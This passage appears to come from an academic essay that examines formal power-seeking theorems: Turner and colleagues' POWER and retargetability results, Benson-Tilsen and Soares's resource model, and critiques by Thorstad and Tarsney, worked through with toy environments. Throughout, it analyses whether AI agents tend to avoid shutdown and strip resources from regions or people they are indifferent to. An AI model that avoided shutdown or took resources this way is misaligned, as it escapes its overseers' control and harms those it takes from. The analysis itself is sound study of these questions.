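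|POWER(s, γ) − POWER(s′, γ)| ≤ (c − b)(1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1, the two states differ in POWER by at most 0.01 when γ is 0.99 and by at most 0.1 when γ is 0.9. An agent in the weaker state can step into the stronger one and then act as if it had started there, so it loses at most one step's worth of reward. Two states ten such steps apart can differ by at most 0.1 when γ is 0.99, and they cannot differ at all when γ is 1. By comparison, the right gate and shutdown in the eight-state environment differ by about 0.17 when γ is 1.

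For a far-sighted agent, POWER is almost the same throughout any region where the agent can move freely, and falls only when it makes a move it can't reverse. Suppose the building's owner removes the locks from the kitchen and the workshop and lets the machine stop anywhere. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the hall, the corridor and both rooms all have a POWER of 5/6, and shutdown has 1/2, so the machine's POWER changes only when it rolls onto the shutdown plate.

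The theorems are most informative about irreversible choices. Turner and colleagues describe a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run options and one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set tends to be optimal and to seek POWER. They think such forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. Shutdown fits this description well because an agent that is permanently off shares no later options with one still running.

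When the two sets overlap, optimal agents may usually avoid the state with more POWER, as in the detour example in the paper's Appendix B. From the more powerful state the agent can reach three long-run options, and from the other it can reach two of the same three. Each option's value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so POWER is the average highest value of three draws (3/4) at the first state and of two draws (2/3) at the second. The agent can reach the two shared options by either route, so visiting the more powerful state is worthwhile only if the extra option is the best, which happens a third of the time. Turner and colleagues explain that POWER depends on the mean of what the agent can achieve, whereas the probability of being optimal is closer to a median.

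A one-way street shows the difference more clearly. A driver passes five parking places, and the last is a scrapyard that no one can leave. At each place the driver can stop for good or drive on, but cannot reverse. If the rewards are independent and identically distributed, a far-sighted driver should pass the first place in four cases out of five, even though this lowers the driver's POWER (from 5/6 to 4/5 with uniform rewards). The driver should finish in the scrapyard in only one case out of five, so Corollary 6.14 is correct about where drivers end up. But someone watching the first place would see most drivers give up options and move closer to the scrapyard.

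### Hidden states and infinite worlds

The theorems assume that the agent always knows which state it is in, which Turner and colleagues acknowledge is false in most real-world tasks. Suppose the doors off the corridor are unmarked, and the owner secretly tosses a coin to decide which one leads to the kitchen. The machine can end up in either room but cannot choose which. This puts it in the same position as on the worst of the uneven floors, and with uniform rewards shutdown is optimal half the time. An agent can therefore lose the benefit of an option because it doesn't know how to reach it.

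A standard way to turn such a problem back into an MDP is to treat the agent's beliefs as the states. The machine would then start in the state "50% sure that the kitchen is on the left". But a belief can assign any probability between 0 and 1, so there may be infinitely many states, and the theorems require finitely many. The reward for a belief is also an average of the rewards in the situations it covers, so we cannot freely reshuffle rewards among beliefs. Turner and Tadepalli avoid this assumption in their later work by proving results about how a decision procedure responds to its parameters.

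In an infinite world, two sets of options can each contain a copy of the other, much as we can pair the whole numbers with the even numbers, so neither set counts as larger in the theorems' sense. "At least half of an orbit" also has no clear meaning when the orbit is infinite, unless someone specifies how to measure its parts. A modeller can make the world finite by rounding, for example by recording the machine's position to the nearest centimetre, but the number of states in each room then depends on the rounding.

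### Which differences count

The probability that shutdown is best can depend on what the modeller includes in the state, even when the machine and the building stay the same. Suppose the machine has two buttons, and the state includes a log of the first eleven presses. The first press chooses between the plate and the corridor. If the log continues to record presses after the power is off, either choice can lead to 1,024 different final logs. With independent, identically distributed rewards for the final logs, shutdown is best with probability 1/2. If the log stops when the power goes off, shutdown leads to only one final log and the corridor still leads to 1,024, so the probability falls to 1/1,025. Without any log, it was 1/3.

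A defender of the theorems can fairly reject the model in which the log continues after shutdown. A machine without power can't press buttons, so a model in which its choices still make a difference misrepresents shutdown. Whether an agent can still affect anything after a certain event is a fact about the world that the modeller has to get right.

But finer descriptions cause problems even when they are accurate. If a state specifies the position of every atom, the machine will practically never return to exactly the same state, so there are no cycles and no reversible actions. Shutdown is no longer a single state either, because the air around the motionless machine keeps moving. The corollary about shutdown relies on a description that leaves out these details.

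The best reply is that the designers of a system settle the description when they choose its inputs and decide what its reward can depend on. If a Pac-Man player receives the same "game over" picture however the game ended, no reward function over its inputs can favour one ending over another, so it would be a mistake to count a million different endings. The choice of states is then much less arbitrary, since anyone can inspect the inputs. It also means that part of what the theorems call the environment depends on how people designed the agent.

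### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad uses this dependence to construct a dilemma. He replaces the shutdown state in the eight-state environment with a network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep.

A large enough Dreamland contains a copy of everything the agent could do on the left, and also of everything it could do on the right. Three states are enough if the agent can stay in each of them, because each side has only a gate and two other states. Proposition 6.9 then implies that, at any discount rate, entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions compared with going left, and likewise compared with going right. So the same reasoning that led to the conclusion that agents avoid shutdown here leads to the conclusion that they enter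 something very like it.

The effect can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a far-sighted agent can finish in shutdown or in any of 99 other states, and that all the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Shutdown is best 1% of the time. If we replace it with 900 copies, one of the copies is best about 90% of the time (900/999). If the agent must value all the copies alike, they count as a single draw and the figure is 1% again. If the copies fall into ten groups, and the agent must value the members of each group alike, the figure is about 9% (10/109). The result depends on how many groups of copies the agent can value differently, not on the total number of copies.

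Thorstad argues that if Turner and colleagues accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger is easy to remove, because we can build a Dreamland and teach artificial agents about it.

One good reply to this is that the outside world also contains computers. If an agent could count the same sheep on one of them for as long as it chose, and its goals distinguished between the two places, the outside would contain a copy of Dreamland and much else. For far-sighted agents, the theorem would then favour staying out. Another good reply is that an agent that enters Dreamland at the first opportunity does no work. Anyone who wanted a useful system would have to give it goals that keep it outside, at least until its work is finished, and those goals might make shutdown unattractive again.

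Thorstad is more sympathetic to rejecting the conclusion. A sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are much the same and would value them similarly, so adding more would hardly change its behaviour. But if replacing one shutdown state with a large network makes no difference, we cannot infer much about shutdown from its representation as a single state. According to Thorstad, Turner and colleagues would then have to give up the counting argument that led them to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

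A defender could answer that we should count outcomes separately only if they differ in value under a plausible goal. Most goals that people give to machines concern the outside world, and under them every way of being switched off has much the same value, so shutdown is still one outcome among many. I think this is the best available reply, but we must also apply the rule outside Dreamland. If the polishing machine's goal concerns only whether the hall floor is clean, the kitchen and the workshop count as one outcome too, and possibly the same one as shutdown. The defender therefore needs evidence about which outcomes differ in value under real goals, which the theorems do not provide.

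Dreamland's argument correctly applies one of the theorems, so it is not a counterexample to them. It shows that the count can change completely when we add distinctions that make no difference to anyone outside the model.

### Whether richness strengthens the result

Turner and colleagues suggest that more complex environments probably create stronger incentives to seek power. The bound that Turner and Tadepalli later proved supports this for environments with many places to stay. But a complex environment is less likely to have exact symmetries.

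We can see both effects by combining the uneven floor with the lift that gave the polishing machine twelve rooms beyond the corridor. Suppose that, one time in ten, the machine ends up in one of the eleven rooms it was not aiming for, each with equal probability. With uniform rewards, the probability that shutdown is optimal is:

| Rooms beyond the corridor | Machine always reaches its chosen room | Machine misses one time in ten |
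|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| 12 | 7.7% | 12.3% |
| Limit as the number grows | 0% | 5% |

Adding rooms makes shutdown much less attractive on average, though the errors keep the figure from falling below 5%. The exact claim about every orbit, however, fails by a wider margin as the building grows. Among the goals that give 1 to every state except one, shutdown wins by two to one with two rooms and by twelve to one with twelve, because each added room is another that the machine might need to avoid and cannot be sure of avoiding. A richer environment therefore strengthens the average tendency away from shutdown, as long as the agent can still steer, but weakens the case for a theorem that holds for every set of reward values.

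This assumes that the extra rooms are real options. An engineer can find out whether the lift works, whether the machine can get off the plate and how often it enters the wrong room. Any accurate model would have to reflect these facts. The modeller can choose how many states a room counts as, but the number has predictive value only if it reflects what the agent can detect and what its goal distinguishes.

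This limits how much we can infer about narrow optimizers from a rich environment alone. A route planner's states, for example, might contain only the positions of vans and parcels. Connecting it to the internet may give its actions many new effects, but its reward function cannot distinguish between most of them, so they add few or no options to the model that matches its goal. If its reward also depended on customer reviews, sales or the behaviour of other companies, the same connection could add many options.

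## Resource acquisition and conflict with other agents

Turner and colleagues prove that optimal policies tend to lead to larger sets of options, but they only conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. An agent can keep its options open without taking anything from anyone. For example, a traveller who renews a passport keeps many destinations available, and other travellers can do the same, whereas a traveller who buys every seat on a flight gains options at other people's expense.

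The conjecture does not follow from the theorems, because an MDP has no separate category for resources. It represents money, fuel and computing time only as differences between states. To show that agents gather resources, a modeller would have to show that states with more resources lead to more options, meaning that the options they lead to contain a copy of those available from states with fewer. Theorem 6.13 also describes only where far-sighted agents end up, so it does not cover resources that an agent saves for years and then spends entirely on one irreversible project.

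Benson-Tilsen and Soares had already modelled resources directly in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). They ask when one agent with one goal will take resources from a part of the world that the goal does not concern, rather than how many goals favour an action.

### A world divided into regions

In their model, the universe consists of finitely many regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action can use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Technology also counts as a resource. For example, the modeller can represent space travel by making the agent's actions in a distant region ineffective until it has spent the resources needed for the journey. The regions affect one another only through the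 agent's pool of resources.

The agent's utility function assigns a value to the final state of each region, and the agent maximises the sum:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term stays the same whatever happens there. Anything the agent does in such a region is purely instrumental.

A "cheap lunch" is a course of action within one region that returns all the resources it uses and at some point produces more. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. Their formal definition is stricter than this example because it requires every step to return what it used, which excludes investments that use more than they return at first and produce a surplus only later.

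Theorem 1 concerns a region to which the agent is indifferent. If a cheap lunch there needs only resources that some optimal strategy leaves free, then at least one optimal strategy takes new resources from the region. So taking them does the agent's goal no harm, but the agent may have no reason to bother. Theorem 2 adds the reason. Let u be the best result the agent can achieve in all the other regions without any resources from region i. Then:

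Suppose the agent is indifferent to region i, and a compatible cheap lunch there provides the resources for a strategy elsewhere that is worth more than u. Then every optimal strategy takes new resources from region i.

The theorem holds because a strategy that takes nothing from region i achieves at most u elsewhere, and the region itself is worth the same to the agent either way. A strategy that achieves more than u elsewhere must therefore be better. Theorem 3 covers an agent that cares somewhat about region i. If the region's state can change the agent's utility by at most Δ, the same conclusion holds when a strategy achieves more than u + Δ elsewhere.

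Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound, because an agent satisfies it by taking a single unit of resources from a region, or by buying that unit from the region's inhabitants. In this model, an agent trades as long as trade brings in more resources than force would. They think we can rely on a machine to trade only while it is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

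### An example with two regions

"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" illustrates its theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells that read 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step the agent can burn one cell in each region, which permanently turns a 0 or a 1 into an X and yields a unit of energy. It can also use a unit of energy to change a 0 in a region into a 1, or a 1 into a 0.

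Suppose there are two regions, Home and Away, each with six cells that all read 0. The agent starts with no energy and has plenty of time. It wants as many 1s as possible in Home and is indifferent to Away. If it uses only Home, it has to burn one cell for every cell it changes, so it ends up with three 1s and three Xs. If it burns Away, it gets six units of energy and can change all six cells in Home. It needs all six units, so every optimal strategy burns the whole of Away.

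We can now change one assumption at a time:

| Change to the example | Most 1s in Home without using Away | Most 1s in Home using Away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 |
| Energy from Away works only in Away | 3 | 3 |
| Reaching Away costs 2 units of energy | 3 | 4 |
| Reaching Away costs 4 units of energy | 3 | 2 |
| The agent has only four steps | 3 | 3 |
| Home already reads all 1s | 6 | 6 |

When reaching Away takes four units, the trip is a mistake, even though Away's six units would leave a surplus of two. The agent has to get the four units by burning four cells in Home, which leaves only two that it can turn into 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that an agent will strip a region it has no preferences about "whenever doing so yields net resources". This example is an exception to that claim, which goes further than their theorem.

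With a deadline of four steps, the agent can change at most three cells in Home, one in each step after the first. Burning the other three provides enough energy for that, so any energy from Away would be left over.

Where the two results in a row are equal, the agent has no reason either to burn Away or to spare it, and by Theorem 1 some optimal strategies burn it. Removing the incentive to burn Away therefore does not protect it, because its survival still depends on how the agent breaks ties.

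A similar calculation applies to the argument that a powerful AI would leave people alone because the rest of the universe has far more energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that the agent could take the energy here as well, and that each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day. Suppose we add a third region with six cells that nobody cares about. Home needs only six units, so the agent can get them all from the third region and no longer needs Away. If Home had twelve cells to change, the agent would burn both Away and the third region. The reply is right about goals that more resources always advance, but not about goals that the agent can fully achieve with resources from elsewhere.

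### Agents that care about the region

Now let Away start with six 1s, each worth w to the agent, while a 1 in Home is still worth 1. The agent gains one more 1 in Home for every two cells it burns in Away, so it strips Away if w is below 0.5 and leaves it alone if w is above 0.5. Theorem 3 gives the same threshold, because 6 is greater than 3 + 6w only when w is below 0.5.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the result for indifferent agents unsurprising and compares it to his grinding coffee beans every morning without a thought for their welfare. For agents that do care, he points out that human designers would presumably choose the weights. If they gave the region where people live a high weight, the agent would move resources into that region.

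A high weight on a region does not by itself protect the people in it. If Away starts with six 0s and its inhabitants want to keep them, an agent that gives Away a weight of 2 will still burn all of Home to turn every cell in Away into a 1. People are safe only if the agent's goal ranks the states of their region roughly as they do. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think this is unlikely by default because human preferences are complicated. Thorstad notes that their theorems do not support this claim, so it needs a separate argument.

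Thorstad also suggests simple safeguards. For example, the agent could estimate how likely people are to judge an action morally acceptable rather than catastrophic, and reduce the action's value accordingly. This might suit a language model, which has learned a good deal about moral judgements, but it would not help with a program that schedules forklifts, which cannot make the estimate.

Narrow systems can easily meet the conditions of Theorem 2. Consider a heating controller that is scored only on office temperature and can divert hot water from a storeroom. If the offices need the heat, an optimal controller will let the storeroom freeze. It takes a resource from a region to which it is indifferent, and it needs no concept of a storeroom to do so. But it has no incentive to acquire money or computing power, because it cannot use either to warm the offices. The theorem gives us reason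 to expect a narrow optimizer to neglect whatever its score leaves out, but only among the things its actions can affect.

### Separate worlds

A thought experiment from the literature on power-seeking considers an extreme version of the case without transfers. A person in one half of a universe specifies a utility function for a powerful AI in the other half, and from then on neither half can affect the other. The AI's utility is the sum of what happens in the two halves, so the person's half adds a constant that the AI can't change. Even if its goal is badly wrong, the AI has no instrumental reason to harm the person or take the person's resources, provided that it judges actions by their effects. It may still fill its own half with things the person considers worthless, because separation doesn't solve the problem of specifying a good goal.

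No useful system is this isolated, since somebody has to receive its output. But a system can affect the world without gaining any resources from it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use one function for how an action changes a region and another for the resources the agent gets from it, and an instrumental reason to take from the region depends on the second function. A storm-forecasting program can cause a harbour to close, but the closure does nothing to improve its next forecast. A program that manages an advertising account can spend money, earn revenue and spend that too. The advertising program can accumulate resources much more easily, even if the forecasts affect people's lives more.

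A forecasting program's output may bring in resources through its operators, for example if they respond to alarming forecasts by buying more sensors. Ruling out an incentive of this kind requires examining how people respond to the system as well as its technical connections.

### When one agent's gain is another's loss

The Bit Universe contains only one agent, so Benson-Tilsen and Soares can include others only as part of how a region behaves, and they must assume the agent can predict what those others will do. Turner and colleagues also say they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" policies that seek POWER tend to disempower other agents. They cite work on two-player games in which an agent that minimised a human's empowerment behaved adversarially, while agents that maximised it were helpful. Both objectives concerned the human's empowerment, so the results do not show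 how an agent seeking power only for itself would behave.

Tarsney gives an example in which power is not rivalrous. Some friends ordering a pizza all prefer mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that if any of them suggested something else, the rest would agree. Each of them can bring about any outcome, so in Tarsney's sense they all have absolute power at once. Tarsney thinks that power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and will not defer, but leaves the exact conditions for others to work out.

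We can see how much depends on the agents' goals if we let one person place the order. Suppose two people share a pizza with a single topping, and the value of each topping to each person is uniform between 0 and 1. With four toppings on the menu, the person ordering can expect 0.8 on average, and with nine toppings 0.9. The effect on the companion depends on how their tastes are related:

| Companion's tastes | Four toppings | Nine toppings |
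|---|---|---|
| Identical | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Unrelated | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exactly opposite | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A longer menu always gives the person ordering more power, but it harms the companion only if their tastes are opposed. However, if the companion was going to order from the longer menu and the other person takes over, the companion's expected value falls from 0.9 to 0.5 even when their tastes are unrelated. Two agents can therefore conflict over control of a shared resource without having opposed goals.

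Jacob Stavrianos, in a project that Turner mentored, defined a player's power as the highest expected reward the player could obtain, given how the others are playing, averaged over the goals the player might have. Stavrianos proved that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the sum of the players' powers is at least that total. The sum equals the total only at a Nash equilibrium, where every player is already playing the best response to the others.

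In the game of matching pennies, for example, Ann and Ben each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match and Ben wins if they differ, and the winner gets 1. Suppose both show heads 80% of the time. Ann could win 80% of the rounds by always showing heads, and Ben could win 80% by always showing tails, so their powers add up to 1.6. If Ben starts showing heads half the time, Ann's power falls to 0.5 while Ben's stays at 0.8. If Ann then does the same, Ben's power also falls to 0.5 and the total is 1.

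Ann lost power because Ben stopped making a mistake she could exploit, but Ben's power did not rise. Stavrianos infers that power becomes scarcer as agents become more skilled. The proof covers only constant-sum games. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, offers a hypothesis about games in which the agents' goals partly agree.

A system does not have to be broadly competent to disempower someone within a game like this, and the harm depends on what people have staked on the game. A strong chess engine leaves a human opponent with almost no power to win, but the loss is confined to the game because the engine cannot use a win for anything else. A program that bids in auctions may be just as narrow, but the lots it wins are no longer available to other bidders, who may have needed them.

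### The chance of success and the cost of failure

Even when one agent can gain only at another's expense, its attempt to gain may fail. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, Joseph Carlsmith holds that agents pursuing problematic objectives will generally have incentives to gain power, "other things equal". Those other things include the agent's chance of success, what it could lose by trying, and how well it could do without trying.

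Let S be the value to the agent of succeeding, F the value of failing and B the value of its best alternative. If p is the probability of success, the attempt is worthwhile when pS + (1 − p)F is greater than B, which means

p > (B − F)/(S − F)

Suppose Away has an owner who may catch the agent and switch it off, leaving no 1s in Home. In the original example, S is 6, F is 0 and B is 3, so the agent should try only if its chance of success is better than even. If Home already has five 1s, B rises to 5 and the chance must be more than five in six. If the goal also includes a penalty for taking, the required chance is higher still.

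In Bostrom's extreme example, an agent keeps acquiring resources to check its paperclip count because acquiring them carries no risk in that scenario. If the agent were already 99.9% sure of its count, and each attempt to get more equipment carried a 1% risk that someone would destroy the paperclips, it would do better to stop. Tarsney adds that in a world with many powerful actors, the pursuit of power typically carries great risks and rules out some attractive alternatives.

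A narrow system usually has a poor chance of taking anything large, and a failed attempt could end whatever it was already achieving. Failing to get something small may do no harm. If a scheduling program requests extra memory every time it runs, and a refusal leaves it no worse off than if it had not asked, F equals B and the request is worthwhile at any chance of success. Narrow optimizers are therefore likely to have the strongest incentive to acquire resources when they can make small, repeated claims on something they share with others. If an operator penalized the program for each refused request, F would be lower than B, and the program would do better to ask only when it had a reasonable chance of getting the memory.

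## How much competence the results require

The theorems about optimal policies assume that the agent always makes the best possible choice, but Turner and Tadepalli showed that the counting argument does not need this assumption. Agents that choose badly, at random, or by rules unrelated to goals can also avoid shutdown under most of their possible settings. This seems to strengthen the claim about narrow optimizers considerably, because the result can cover a system that isn't good at anything.

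### Three rules for choosing an outcome

Take the three-outcome version of Pac-Man again, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 assigned to death, a cherry and an apple in some order. A maximizer picks the outcome with the highest utility, and a minimizer picks the one with the lowest. A satisficer accepts any outcome whose utility reaches some threshold, here 3, and picks one of the acceptable outcomes at random. The last three columns show each rule's chance of survival:

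| Death | Cherry | Apple | Maximizer | Minimizer | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | | | 67% | 67% | 67% |

The minimizer always picks the outcome its utility function ranks last, yet it survives in as many rows as the maximizer. The satisficer is certain to survive in two rows and has an even chance of surviving in the other four.

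The three averages agree because each rule chooses based only on the outcomes' utilities. The six rows contain every arrangement of the utilities once, so each rule must choose each outcome equally often, and two of the three outcomes involve survival. If there were 99 ways to survive and one way to die, an agent using any of the three rules would survive 99% of the time on average, provided the satisficer always had an acceptable option.

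The table shows that a modest target does not by itself give a satisficer less reason than a maximizer to avoid shutdown, since most of the acceptable outcomes may still require survival. This matters because settling for "good enough" seems like a natural safeguard. A designer could make the satisficer die in four rows out of six by adding a rule that it must choose death whenever death is acceptable, but the safeguard would then come from the rule's special treatment of death, not from the modest target.

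### Retargetability and the counting proof

Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable if reshuffling its settings can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another. Let f(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure chooses an outcome in set A when its setting is θ. The setting can be a utility function, as in the table, or any other adjustable input. In the simplest version, a procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single reshuffling φ works for every setting that favours A:

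if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(A | φθ) < f(B | φθ)

For the maximizer, let A contain only death, and let B contain the cherry and the apple. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry turns the first row of the table into the third, and the second row into the fifth. Ties aside, at least half of every orbit therefore favours survival, by the same pairing as in the proof for optimal policies.

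Swapping death with the apple works equally well and leads to the two remaining rows. To make use of several reshufflings at once, Turner and Tadepalli define an n-fold version. A procedure is n-fold retargetable from A to B if, for each orbit, there are reshufflings φ₁, …, φₙ that meet three conditions for every setting θ in the orbit that favours A:

- Each of the settings φ₁θ, …, φₙθ favours B.
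- The procedure allows each of these settings.
- Two different reshufflings never lead to the same setting, even from different starting points.

Their Theorem 3.6 states that in every orbit of such a procedure

(number of settings that favour B) ≥ n × (number of settings that favour A)

The proof generalizes the count that limits how often shutdown can be optimal. Suppose k settings in an orbit favour A. The first reshuffling turns them into k distinct settings that favour B. The second produces another k, and by the third condition none of these is among the first k. After n reshufflings, nk distinct settings favour B. For the maximizer in Pac-Man, k and n are both 2, which accounts for the four rows in which it survives.

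The proof fails without the third condition, which is easy to overlook. An appendix to the paper describes a contrived rule for the same game under which Pac-Man dies in three of the six arrangements and survives in the other three. Swapping death's number with either of the others always reverses the choice, so each swap turns the three fatal arrangements into safe ones. But both swaps produce the same three safe arrangements, so there are as many safe arrangements as fatal ones, not twice as many.

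### Rules that pass and rules that fail

Theorem 3.6 does not require planning, learning or goals, so it covers some very simple procedures. One ignores its settings and picks an outcome at random. In the three-outcome game, it survives with probability 2/3 under every setting. No setting makes death more likely than survival, so the procedure meets the condition trivially.

Another procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 as its setting and chooses death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. Swapping 1 for any other number changes the choice to survival, so five of the six settings lead to survival. This rule has no utilities and no representation of a ghost. But the majority depends entirely on how the rule's designer assigned the numbers. If the rule chose death for every number except 6, five of the six settings would lead to death in the same game. Whoever designs a system's settings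 therefore has some control over which outcomes most of them produce.

A rule that always chooses shutdown fails the retargetability condition, because changing its setting never changes its choice. Such a rule can still be highly competent. A polishing machine might navigate a crowded building every evening, avoiding people and furniture, to park on the plate that cuts its power. If no adjustment to its goals can change where it parks, it is not retargetable away from shutdown, despite its skill at navigation.

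Turner and Tadepalli also prove a general result about rules that depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. If B contains n copies of A, and the reshufflings leave the full list of options unchanged, every such rule favours B over A by at least n to one in every orbit. This covers the maximizer, the minimizer, the satisficer, an agent that samples a few options and takes the best of them, and a "quantilizer", which picks at random from some top fraction of its options.

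All these rules receive their utilities in advance, but the paper also considers a simple learner. In a bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly picks one of a few actions and sees what reward it gets. Here there are five actions, and the learner uses an "ε-greedy" strategy: it usually takes the action that has looked best so far, but with probability ε it tries another at random. After T trials it settles on whichever action has looked best. The probability that it settles on the truly best action is at least

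1 − (1 − ε/4)^T

With the paper's 100 trials and ε at 0.1, the guaranteed figure is 92%. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that the learner is fourfold retargetable from any one action to the other four. With ten trials, the guaranteed figure drops to 22%, and a learner that starts with a high estimate for one action may never discover that another is better.

These cases seem to prove that an agent's thinking hardly matters. The agent is more likely to choose from the larger set, by about the same margin, whether it picks the best outcome, the worst, an acceptable one or a random one. On this reading, the tendency comes from the environment, and almost any decision procedure placed there will show it.

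### Choosing an outcome and reaching it

This reading leaves out the skill needed to bring about the chosen outcome. In the Pac-Man examples, the rule selects an outcome from a list, and in the model that outcome then occurs. In the full game, a player that picks a final screen at random needs the same extraordinary skill as an optimal player to reach that exact screen, even though it has no preferences.

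Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge the difference in a footnote, where they contrast turning a steering wheel at random with driving to a randomly chosen destination. A player that presses buttons at random will probably meet a ghost early and end on one of the relatively few final screens possible at that stage. Random action and random choice of outcome therefore lead to opposite results, although neither involves a goal. The rules in the table differ greatly in what they select, but all of them carry out the selection perfectly.

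The bandit learner does not have this advantage, but its task requires very little skill. It can try each option with a single action, and a few dozen trials are usually enough to compare them all. This case shows that learning can replace optimal choice when every option is one action away.

The theorem can support opposite predictions about the same button. Suppose that a player in a game will die unless its first action is "down". If the settings assign a reward to each of the five buttons, most of them give the highest reward to one of the other four, so the player presses it and dies. If the settings instead assign rewards to what happens much later, most of them make staying alive the better choice, so a capable player presses "down". Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying, but also less useful in practice, than retargetability over final outcomes.

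Some narrow systems can clearly be retargeted only from one action to another. A program that picks a headline, counts the clicks and then starts afresh with the next article receives its whole reward at once. We can retarget it from any headline to any other, but that gives no reason to expect it to keep itself running.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply their theory to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which skill makes an obvious difference. The player explores a temple full of traps and collects items. Rewards are rare, and the player must make a long series of correct moves to earn the first, which is for picking up a key. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether a decision procedure will leave the first room.

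The analysis starts with an ideal player whose reward depends on the screen it sees after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible if the player leaves the room, because it can then hold different items, have different scores and stand in different places. If at least n times as many screens require leaving as do not, the reward functions that favour leaving outnumber the others by at least n to one. The analysis gives no value for n, but it is clearly very large.

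As in Pac-Man, most of these reward functions assign unrelated numbers to almost identical screens. The authors also consider a much simpler kind that a designer might plausibly write, which gives a fixed number of points for each type of item the player holds at the end. It has only four adjustable numbers, because a player can finish with a key or nothing by staying in the first room, or with a sword, a torch or an amulet by leaving. By swapping the key's value with that of each other item, the authors show that when all the values are positive, leaving scores higher under at least three times as many assignments of values as staying does. This partly answers the complaint that power-seeking theorems count only bizarre goals, although it still gives equal weight to every way of assigning the four values.

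The ideal player can search every possible sequence of moves, but a real learning algorithm has to discover the way out of the first room. DQN, a 2015 algorithm that trains a neural network to estimate the value of each action, fails to do so. Turner and Tadepalli did not run DQN themselves but relied on a published result in which the basic version scored zero, which means that it never picked up the first key. The player needs that key to leave the room, and the other items are outside. DQN would therefore receive no reward during training, whatever values a designer gave to the four items. Changing the values could not affect what it learned, so it is not retargetable out of the first room. It stays there under every setting, just as the stubborn rule always chooses death, although nobody designed DQN to stay.

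*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and Lehman, 2019) introduced an algorithm that explores much better than earlier ones. It keeps a record of promising states, returns to one without exploring on the way, and then explores from there. Without game-specific knowledge, it scored over 43,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge, almost four times the previous best. When the developers gave it such knowledge, it averaged over 650,000. A later paper on this family of algorithms, *First return, then explore* (2020), reported better-than-human scores on all the Atari games where earlier algorithms had not achieved them.

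Turner and Tadepalli judge that Go-Explore is probably highly retargetable, since it can find many combinations of items and remember how to reach them. They did not test this by training it on reshuffled item values. Both algorithms are now dated, but comparing them is still useful because the temple, the possible outcomes and the set of reward functions are the same in both cases. The difference in behaviour must therefore come from the algorithms' ability to explore.

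### Whether better training makes systems more retargetable

The authors draw a broader conclusion from this comparison, which they label as speculation, that training algorithms should become more retargetable as they become more useful. They reason that people value algorithms that can teach many different tasks, and that such algorithms respond when someone changes the reward.

Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 for staying at the start of Montezuma's Revenge and 0 otherwise. Any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay put. Now suppose the designer moves that reward to the end of the game. A weak algorithm never finds it, but a strong one learns to finish the game. Only the strong algorithm is retargetable from staying at the start to finishing the game.

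Turner and Tadepalli, writing in 2022, use the same reasoning to explain why training an agent was not dangerous at the time. They argue that agents had incentives to stay active against their designers' wishes, but that the algorithms of the time could not teach them the complex sequences of actions needed to do so. They predict that sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that seek power in the real world for most settings of the reward function. The explanation is plausible, but it means that observers cannot tell from the behaviour of weak systems whether the incentive exists, because those systems would look equally harmless either way.

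Retargetability is relative to a set of outcomes, which matters for narrow optimizers. An algorithm that trains chess programs might be able to produce one that wins, one that loses as fast as possible and one that protects its knights. It is then highly retargetable among chess positions, and the theorem gives us reason to expect certain tendencies within chess, such as avoiding an early end to the game. But if no reward could make the algorithm train a program that acquires a server, it is not retargetable towards acquiring servers, however well its programs play.

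Retargetability is also a property of the training process, whereas power-seeking is a property of the policy that training produces. A trained policy may have no adjustable goal, in which case the count covers the different policies that training could have produced. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the 2022 theorem applies to a wider range of decision rules but still describes a tendency across objectives, not a fact about any fixed agent. Thorstad expects many of his objections to the original theorems to apply to their extensions. A later theorem about trained agents builds on retargetability and is meant to narrow the set of goals to those that training leaves open.

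Turner and Tadepalli hope to extend their results to procedures that improve with time. They conjecture that if a procedure converges to one with a power-seeking tendency, it will show the same tendency after some finite time, under mild conditions. This would cover many methods that eventually find an optimal policy. But that time may be longer than anyone will run the system, and in a rich environment it often will be.

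### Four agents in the same building

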